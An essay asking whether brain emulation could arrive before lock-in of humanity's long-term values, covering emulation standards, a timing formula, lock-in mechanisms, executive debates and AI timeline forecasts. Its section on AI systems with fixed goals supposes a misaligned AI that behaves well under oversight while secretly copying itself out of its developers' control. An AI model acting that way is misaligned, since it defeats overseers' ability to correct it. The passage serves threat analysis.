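# Could brain emulation arrive before humanity's long-term values must be settled?

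## The question and the dates it depends on

Whole brain emulation, often informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its neurons connect and respond to one another, and build a computer model accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being. Neuroscientists would like to use emulation to test theories of the brain, some people hope it would let them outlive their bodies, and economists have wondered how workers who could be copied would affect an economy.

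Humanity may at some point make irreversible decisions about its future, and people disagree about what that future should look like. Some hope that emulated people could think through these questions of value in time. This reflection, called emulated deliberation, would usually run faster than real time. Whether it is a realistic option depends largely on the order of a few events.

### What makes a model an emulation

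*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap whose definitions later work has adopted, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results at some suitable level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom formally model the brain as a system whose state x changes step by step. The next state depends on the inputs I and the present state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output depends on the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its update rule f is also the same, apart from a relabelling of states. No model could match a real brain this strictly for long, because brains plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial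 differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original brain could have behaved as the model does.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so many different inner states could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make something up, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Deliberation about values raises the same problem, since the interesting questions are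 the ones the person has never written about.

A statistical model of brain activity is closer to the biology but can fail in a similar way. Neuroscientists can record many neurons at once, fit a model to the recordings and test how well it predicts what the neurons do next. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, so a model with the wrong mechanism can still score well. The error may only show when someone silences a few neurons or puts the animal in a new situation. They therefore want tests to include behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference. They also propose a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", that a model must meet to count as an emulation. A model that meets it may still not be faithful, because faithfulness depends on how closely its predictions match the living original.

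How faithful would an emulation have to be to deliberate about humanity's values? Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in brain emulation. A model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep and waking, ranks fairly low. A "species generic" emulation ranks higher, with the full range of human behaviour and learning but not the identity of any particular person. An "individual" emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of one brain, ranks above that. They also describe a higher level, an emulation that could pass a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the person cannot tell its answers from the original's.

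Years of reflection would require at least the species generic level, because someone who cannot learn cannot change their mind. Brains learn and remember through plasticity, which is change in synapses and neurons. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a "frozen" emulation without plasticity might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories. If the deliberators are to be specific people whom others trust, the individual level becomes necessary too. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether an emulation would be conscious or the same person as the original. Those questions do not affect the timing, though they may well affect whether anyone accepts the deliberators' conclusions.

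### The long reflection and lock-in

The case for deliberating at length starts from past moral error. The philosopher William MacAskill, in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, cites Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views that their descendants will find appalling. He proposes a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before doing anything irreversible. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he considers short beside a future of billions of years. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, records estimates of the right length from "centuries (or more)" up to millions of years.

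Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions control the long-term future and nobody can change them, which would make such reflection pointless. It could happen without anyone deliberately choosing it. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, expects most future suffering to come from cases where things "unexpectedly pass a point of no return", and comparatively little from carefully considered plans.

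Critics of the long reflection, including Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, argue that bringing the risk of catastrophe close to zero would almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, which are among the decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts safety first and writes that "The rest can wait." A reviewer of the book replied that some philosophy cannot wait, because it bears on which risks to reduce and how much they matter. If the critics are right, humanity would have to do some of its thinking while events continue, which makes faster thinking attractive.

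### Why emulated people

Advocates of brain emulation usually mention three advantages: emulations would start with human values, they could be copied, and they might think fast. Most of these advocates were concerned with a related goal, developing AI safely, so their arguments need some adjustment when the goal is to reflect on humanity's long-term values.

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible route to software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". In a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon argued that an emulated person is a relatively known quantity compared with an AI that engineers design from scratch. The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* goes further, arguing that emulations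 of at least some people could remain almost perfectly loyal to the wishes of their originals.

This argument secures a human starting point, but not necessarily a good human. *3. Uploading*, another online essay, says that human uploads "are not well-aligned". Salamon suggested in an earlier abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, that existing knowledge of psychology could guide the choice of whom to emulate. That seems sensible, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever chooses. The 2026 memo on the AI transition raises a different doubt, which is whether emulations are needed at all. Language models trained on the mass of human writing already contain a rich model of human moral reasoning, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. This objection is stronger if emulations are meant to be samples of human values than if they are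 meant to be people who think and change their minds. An interview records someone's current views, while the long reflection is supposed to find out what views they would eventually reach.

A project could put one question to many copies of the same emulated person, or restore someone from a saved state and try a different line of argument. Salamon observed that a government could use the same technique to keep a person's goals from changing. This is a serious worry for deliberation, because whoever controls the hardware could reset anyone who reached an unwelcome conclusion.

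An emulation's speed-up is the subjective time an emulated person lives through divided by the calendar time that passes in the outside world. Salamon gave the example of the atomic bomb, which she said the United States had four years before the next country. If a leading project had a similar margin and could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, an emulated person would live through 4,000 subjective years in those four calendar years.

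### The timing condition

That illustration leaves out several things that take time. Emulated deliberation comes in time only if

**B + C + D/s ≤ L**

The years in the examples below count from an arbitrary start, and none of the figures is a forecast.

| Symbol | Meaning | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| B | The date on which a faithful emulation of a human brain first runs | A model that cannot learn runs in year 20 and one that learns normally runs in year 26, so B is year 26 |
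| C | The calendar time that people need to check it | Friends and doctors test the emulation for two years, so C is 2 |
| D | The subjective years of deliberation that people want | A panel of emulated people asks for a century, so D is 100 |
| s | The speed-up | The panel lives through 50 years for each year outside, so s is 50 and its century takes 2 calendar years |
| L | The settlement date, after which nobody can revise a given decision about long-term values | Starships that nothing can overtake leave with a fixed charter in year 31, so L is year 31 |

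Here the left side is 26 + 2 + 100/50 = 30, so the panel finishes in year 30, a year before the ships leave. If the ships left in year 29, the panel would finish a year late.

C is easy to overlook. The 2026 memo argues that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning would probably still talk sensibly, but would drift away from the original, much as long-term drug use can change someone's mood and personality. A short conversation would not reveal this. Some tests could run at the emulation's own speed, but comparisons with a living person have to run at that person's speed. The field also lacks agreed standards for such tests, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. A project might start deliberating while the checks continued and discard the results if the emulation failed. C and D/s would then overlap, and the sum would overstate the wait, but nobody could trust the conclusion until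 the last check was complete.

D is the length of the discussion as its participants experience it. MacAskill's version of the long reflection involves 10 billion people over 10,000 years, or 100 trillion person-years, but D in that case is only 10,000 years. Copies can add participants, which helps when the work divides into separate parts but helps less when each step of an argument depends on the one before. The speed-up doesn't shorten anything that living people must do themselves. If ordinary humans have to read the conclusions, object to them and vote, that stage adds calendar time, and D/s is then a minimum.

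Rearranging the condition shows that D, the subjective time available for thought, can be no more than s × (L − B − C). Every calendar year spent on checking therefore reduces this limit by s subjective years. In Salamon's example, one year of checks would reduce the 4,000 years to 3,000. MacAskill's 10,000 years would need ten calendar years at a speed-up of 1,000, and a thousand calendar years at a speed-up of 10. So if emulations can run very fast, whether there is enough time depends almost entirely on B and C. If they run at close to human speed, a large D is out of reach however early they arrive. How large s could be depends on computing hardware.

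L differs from decision to decision, so the same deliberation can finish too late for one and in time for another. A charter for starships may become final on the day they depart, while a rule about inheritance on Earth might stay open for centuries. The 2026 memo describes the long reflection as the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate, which would make B later, s smaller and C longer.

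### Why the dates move together

B and L are hard to forecast separately because both may depend on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. B may depend on it because, as Salamon suggested, a partly controlled AI might build the first emulations. L may depend on it because an AI, or the people who control it, could gain enough power to make the world's institutions permanent. Salamon counted totalitarianism, human extinction and runaway growth in machine intelligence, whether controlled or not, among the states that the world would not leave.

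Emulation might in turn bring L closer, both during its development and once it works. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress on emulation would mostly speed up AI, because engineers could borrow useful mechanisms from the brain long before they could copy a whole one. Salamon argues in her talk that finished emulations could design advanced AI faster than living researchers.

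Suppose transformative AI arrives at date T and long-term values become fixed g years later, so that L = T + g. If neuroscientists reach emulation without AI's help, the condition is B + C + D/s ≤ T + g, and each year's delay in AI gives the deliberators another year. Foresight Institute's workshop reasoned along these lines when it made the strategy conditional on AI timelines that are "not ultra-short". But if emulation has to wait for AI and then takes b years, B = T + b, so T cancels and the condition becomes b + C + D/s ≤ g. The date of transformative AI then makes no difference by itself, and the answer depends on whether g is long enough.

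Treating the two forecasts as independent can make it look possible for emulation to arrive in time when it isn't. If AI is equally likely to arrive in year 10 or year 40, with settlement three years later and emulation five years later, then settlement comes in year 13 or 43 and emulation in year 15 or 45. Treating these dates as independent gives a one-in-four chance that emulation comes first, because it allows emulation in year 15 to be paired with settlement in year 43. That pairing cannot occur, since both dates depend on when AI arrives. Emulation comes two years after settlement in both cases, and checking it and deliberating would take more time.

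## When long-term values would have to be settled

Estimating the settlement date, L, requires understanding how a decision about long-term values becomes permanent. William MacAskill addresses this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and is one of several milestones that count as transformative AI.

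On this definition, a feature of the world locks in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set. Society can keep changing after that. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times over the following centuries, but the future might still differ greatly depending on which country it was. Values are also locked in if rulers could change their minds but almost certainly won't. Since lock-in is a matter of degree, L marks the point at which the chance of revision has become too small to plan around, and reasonable people could put it in different years.

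According to MacAskill, few human arrangements have lasted very long because rulers die, cannot determine what their successors will value, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Rebellions, mistakes, natural disasters, new inventions and foreign rivals disrupt many of the arrangements that remain. A decision becomes permanent only if something removes these sources of change, and advanced AI could weaken all of them.

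### One actor gains lasting control

A government, company or person could gain control of the world by pulling ahead during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps build a better one. A small lead can widen when growth is speeding up. Suppose two countries follow the same path a year apart, and capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third. The leader is twice as capable as its rival after one year, four times as capable after two and eight times after three. If capability doubled once every year, the leader would stay twice as capable.

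Keeping power has usually been harder than taking it, because dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials who may desert them. AI systems that always obeyed the ruler would end that dependence. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. So although emulation would let people reflect for longer, it could also help a dictator stay in power, and its arrival might bring L closer.

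MacAskill expects transformative AI to bring the relevant technologies within "just years or decades". The gap g between transformative AI and settlement would then be a few years to several decades. But the point of no return could come before anyone has the means to rule forever. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure its rule for the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40.

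Whether such a regime lasts for ever depends on how quickly its risk of collapse falls. If it had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in every stage, it would eventually collapse, but it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten stages, which total 10,230 years. If the chance of collapse started at 10 per cent and halved with each stage, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never collapsing. This difference hardly matters for emulated deliberation, because even the less stable regime could easily outlast the deliberators.

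The outcome would stay open if rivals were strong enough to resist, if the ruler still needed the cooperation of human soldiers and officials, or if emergency powers expired before their holder could extend them. A dictator might also choose to give up power or to reflect seriously on what to do with it. MacAskill considers serious reflection less likely under a dictator, because a ruler who never has to answer critics doesn't face a pressure that has often driven moral progress. He also thinks people who win contests for power are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic.

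### AI systems with fixed goals

AI systems could also lock in the future themselves, by seizing power or by receiving it from people. A system whose goals differ from what its developers intended has a reason to avoid correction, which would stop it from pursuing them. It might behave well while people could still retrain it and meanwhile copy itself to computers they do not control. L would then pass before anyone noticed the problem. This could happen as soon as AI can out-plan the people overseeing it, probably at or near superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this case g could be close to zero.

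People could also fix goals on purpose. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen. A dictatorship could fill the world with citizens who sincerely approve of it, so it would hardly need to watch them. Societies without a dictator might give each new generation the moral views of the time, and so lose whatever progress comes from young people starting afresh. Digital people, including emulations, might be able to edit their own beliefs. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and social pressure might push many others to do the same. This is a particular problem for emulated deliberation, because a panel whose members had made themselves incapable of doubt could run for a thousand subjective years without learning anything.

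It is less clear that an AI system's goals would stay fixed on their own. Software can be copied exactly, but a system that keeps learning will also change. Any AI that took power would have to keep its successors loyal, a version of the problem its developers had failed to solve. It could keep an original copy to check later versions against, but only if it valued its present goals enough to do so.

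The outcome stays reversible as long as people can stop, retrain or replace AI systems and understand enough to know when they should. They could lose that understanding gradually. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said he fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They would then depend on systems they could no longer judge, without anyone having taken control by force.

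### Laws and treaties enforced by AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent, and MacAskill summarises the method. The power would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the system control over the police and the army, or build every military and police robot to obey it. It would store copies in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all, and reload the original from time to time to check whether the working versions had drifted from their goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

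One country could do this within its own borders, and two could do it jointly through a treaty. Under a treaty, each side would also have to verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the terms, which depends on better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI, so this mechanism might take longer than an AI takeover.

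The terms might be written much earlier, though. Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), points out that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In his example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome every rival. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both sides value resources by order of magnitude, each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is a hundred times 1 and a hundredth of 10,000. An agreement to split everything equally would guarantee each side 5,000.

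An equal split becomes less attractive as the winner becomes clearer. In this model, a side would refuse one if it put its own chances of winning above about 92 per cent. Governments therefore have a reason to sign a treaty before transformative AI, or very early in an intelligence explosion. If they sign before emulated people exist, emulated people could not advise on the treaty.

The difficulty of enforcing such a treaty weakens this conclusion. Moorhouse acknowledges that once one side becomes confident of taking most of the resources, it has a strong reason to break the agreement, and no higher authority can stop it. He suggests that both sides could grow in step and retaliate against small violations. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked somewhat like this, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty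 limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other, but the United States left it in 2002. Until AI can enforce a treaty against the wishes of its signatories, an early agreement about the far future would probably be about as fragile. It is therefore better to date L for a treaty from the start of reliable enforcement than from the signing.

Moorhouse suggests giving agreements expiry dates or limiting which resources they cover. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds caps on the share of future resources that anyone can stake, and ways to void deals that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them. A constitution can also include an amendment procedure. An AI that faithfully enforced such a constitution would protect people's ability to change their minds, so AI enforcement makes values permanent only if the constitution itself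 makes them permanent.

### The first division of space

Nearly all the resources people could ever use lie outside the solar system, and nobody owns them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first holds one could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill considers several ways to divide these resources. If the rule is first come, first served, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins win. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time. A carefully designed allocation might be fairer, but any error in its design could last as long as the property rights do.

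A contest over the solar system's resources might come first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* estimates that a country or company that captured those resources could have about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could then outgrow every rival without fighting any of them. In a conversation published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could lock other countries out of space if SpaceX's Starship rocket gives it around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. This lead depends on rockets, so it could come before transformative AI.

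Interstellar settlement would need far more industry. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours could send small craft, travelling close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. A civilisation that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would need about six weeks to collect what the whole Sun emits in an hour. But a thousandth of the Sun's output is more than 20 billion times the energy humanity uses today, and reaching it would take about 34 doublings. If industry doubled every year after transformative AI, this would take 34 years, and if it doubled every two months, less than six. A first claim on a few nearby stars would need much less energy. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 per cent of light speed takes at least as much energy as the world now uses in about eight hours, although nobody knows how to build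 such a craft.

A launch does not always settle who gets a star, because a later, faster ship may arrive first. A ship travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light years away, so one that left 800 years later at nine-tenths of light speed would overtake it. Only ships launched near the speed of light can't be overtaken. Even those need not carry fixed values, because the craft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for further instructions. If the craft obeyed, people on Earth could keep thinking about how to use distant stars while the craft travelled, and L for the use of those stars could be centuries later than L for their ownership. An agreement to postpone claims would keep both ownership and use open.

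The argument also depends on defence staying easier than attack. Castles and trenches favoured defenders, as MacAskill notes, until new weapons overcame them. Distance makes it hard to attack another star, and a cloud of dust could wreck a ship that arrived near light speed. But nobody has tested either advantage in practice. If attackers turned out to have the upper hand, the first division of space would be as temporary as most borders on Earth.

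### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders have already begun arguing in public about one of these mechanisms, the voluntary transfer of decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. He had also said that in many cases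 people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Amodei replied to Axios that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

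Amodei also accused rival executives of talking about human control without changing what they build. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less in practice than they sound. This seems right, since they all sell systems that automate more and more work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Amodei also warned that AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such limits could delay superintelligence and leave more time before L.

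The distinction Amodei draws in his 2024 essay works well for driving but less well for the economy. Deciding who receives what is a large part of what governments do, and a society that automated these decisions one by one could end up governed by AI without ever having chosen to be.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry already expect AI to sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's report on his lecture, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), quotes him as saying that they expect this outcome because they feel it is "inevitable", not because they think it is good. Ball later published the lecture as an essay on how people could keep control of their institutions. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but could see no other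 option once superintelligence existed.

Much of this evidence comes from unnamed sources, and the named executives lead competing companies. It shows that some people close to the technology expect to face the choice soon, but not that a handover would be permanent. Their resignation to a handover could bring L closer, because people who believe that nobody can prevent one have little reason to build ways to reverse it.

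### Is there a single settlement date?

Some people expect long-term values to be settled when superintelligence arrives or soon after. MacAskill comes close to this view when he writes that the world might move "quite suddenly" from an open future to one whose course seems clear. This would require someone to have both the ability and the desire to fix the future, and to succeed despite opposition. The mechanisms above make the ability plausible. As evidence of the desire, MacAskill points to the long history of attempts to eliminate rival beliefs, from the Albigensian Crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, to the purges of Stalin and Pol Pot.

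Most of these examples also show how hard it has been to succeed for long. Hitler's regime lasted 12 years and Pol Pot's less than four. The crusade against the Cathars had a more lasting effect. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Nobody had to keep ruling southern France to make that permanent, because no Cathars were left to revive the faith. Destroying a group or tradition can therefore settle part of the future without advanced AI, even if the regime responsible soon falls.

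MacAskill describes sudden change, but he expects the variance in how valuable the future could be, a measure of how much remains undecided, to fall by only about a third this century. If he is right, many important questions will still be open in 2100, even in a world that has had superintelligence for decades.

Others doubt that any settlement would last. They argue that the effects of present decisions "wash out" because history keeps overturning what people build. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. Past instability is weak evidence about the future if its causes are about to disappear. That seems a fair reply for instability caused by death and disloyal soldiers. It is weaker for surprises from new technology, which would end only when there was little left to invent, and nobody knows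 how far away that is.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in is among the weakest parts of his case. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no detailed technical report supports it. But his claim was that societies could be stable for billions of years, and a much shorter lock-in could be enough to keep emulated deliberation from mattering. If a regime lasted 500 years and then collapsed, humanity could choose again, but the deliberators could contribute only if they, or a record of their conclusions, had survived under a government that might not want them to.

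A third possibility is that values will be settled piecemeal. This fits the definition of lock-in best, since each feature of the world can lock in at a different time. A treaty between great powers might become hard to revise within a few years of transformative AI, the ownership of the solar system some years later, and the use of distant galaxies much later still. Deliberation that finished too late to shape the treaty could still inform the later decisions.

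But early decisions can determine later ones. If one country controls the solar system, it will probably also decide who receives the stars. MacAskill similarly imagines the whole world committing to a few minimal moral norms that lead step by step to much more extensive lock-in. So the most important date is when the people who will make the remaining decisions stop being open to persuasion. On present arguments, that could happen anywhere from the arrival of superintelligence to several decades later, or much later still if several powers remain independent and keep their agreements temporary.

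### How much deliberation people want

Estimates of how long humanity should reflect range from centuries to millions of years. The online explainer *What is the "long reflection"?* gives intermediate figures of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" and perhaps a million years. Early discussions that MichaelA cites mention thousands of years of reflection, possibly aided by improved cognitive ability.

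None of these figures seems to rest on an estimate of how long the thinking would take. MacAskill's 10,000 years, for instance, is a figure for how much time humanity could spare. The philosophical work might take much less time than that, or more if progress depends on new generations growing up with new ideas, as MacAskill suspects it may.

The speed-up that emulated people would need follows from D and the calendar time left after they pass their checks. The table uses three centuries as an example of the shortest proposal.

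| Subjective deliberation (D) | Speed-up needed if 4 years remain | Speed-up needed if 20 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 75 | 15 |
| 10,000 years | 2,500 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 years | 250,000 | 50,000 |

If L comes 20 years after the checks instead of 4, the required speed-up falls by a factor of five. Raising D from three centuries to a million years increases the required speed-up by a factor of more than 3,000, so the uncertainty about D matters far more here than the uncertainty about L.

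*What is existential security* lists the three phases of Ord's plan of putting safety first as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, and a long reflection in ordinary time would depend heavily on it. With a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Emulated people running a thousand times faster would need only ten calendar years, and would face about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at the same annual risk. They could therefore begin before the world was fully safe, which ordinary humans planning to reflect for 10,000 years could not sensibly do.

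A superintelligence that shared human aims might shorten the reflection further by finding the best arguments and explaining them to the people who had to decide. This would reduce D, and perhaps the need for emulations as well. But those people would first have to decide whether to trust its judgement about values, which is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to answer.

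## Forecasts of transformative AI

Most of the ways that humanity's long-term values could become permanent depend on transformative AI, so the date by which they must be settled depends heavily on when it arrives. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The earliest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. The group moved its forecasts sharply earlier in November 2026, after an outside evaluator reported that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

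The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones that could arrive months or years apart. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a higher bar than TED-AI, but many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

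### Faster progress at Anthropic

The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

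Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on dozens of benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

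METR also guessed that AI's own research work caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, to estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is about 80 per cent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Three months earlier, the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November, even with the settings of its most aggressive author. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt, who also models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

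Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The redacted parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, so the public has to trust the judgement behind the figure of 1.7. METR took no payment from Anthropic and could disclose which conclusions depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

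At least once, the private evidence pointed to faster progress than the public version did. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same document, although Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

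### How much AI helps the researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Training compute did not start growing faster, so all the extra progress had to come from better software. If the two had contributed equally before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

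Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, doubling the rate of software discovery without extra computing power takes about four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so labour must keep growing to sustain the pace. Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times the labour, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls.

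Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but he came to doubt speed-ups as large as twelvefold. Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. The calculation assumes that fifty times as many people work only about seven times as fast, because people working in parallel get in one another's way. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli works out that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The full effect of AI must be larger, because the comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but that help can't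 easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

His other argument is that part of the acceleration comes from faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli therefore expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does. If he is right, forecasts that start from 1.7 start too high.

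The staff polls are inconclusive. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people judge their own productivity poorly.

### From an acceleration to dates

The AI Futures Project had been shortening its forecasts before METR's report. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI agents had improved at long programming tasks faster than the forecasters expected. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and traced it to reasoning models. But few observers thought AI itself was causing the acceleration. Around the same time, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of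 an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress much.

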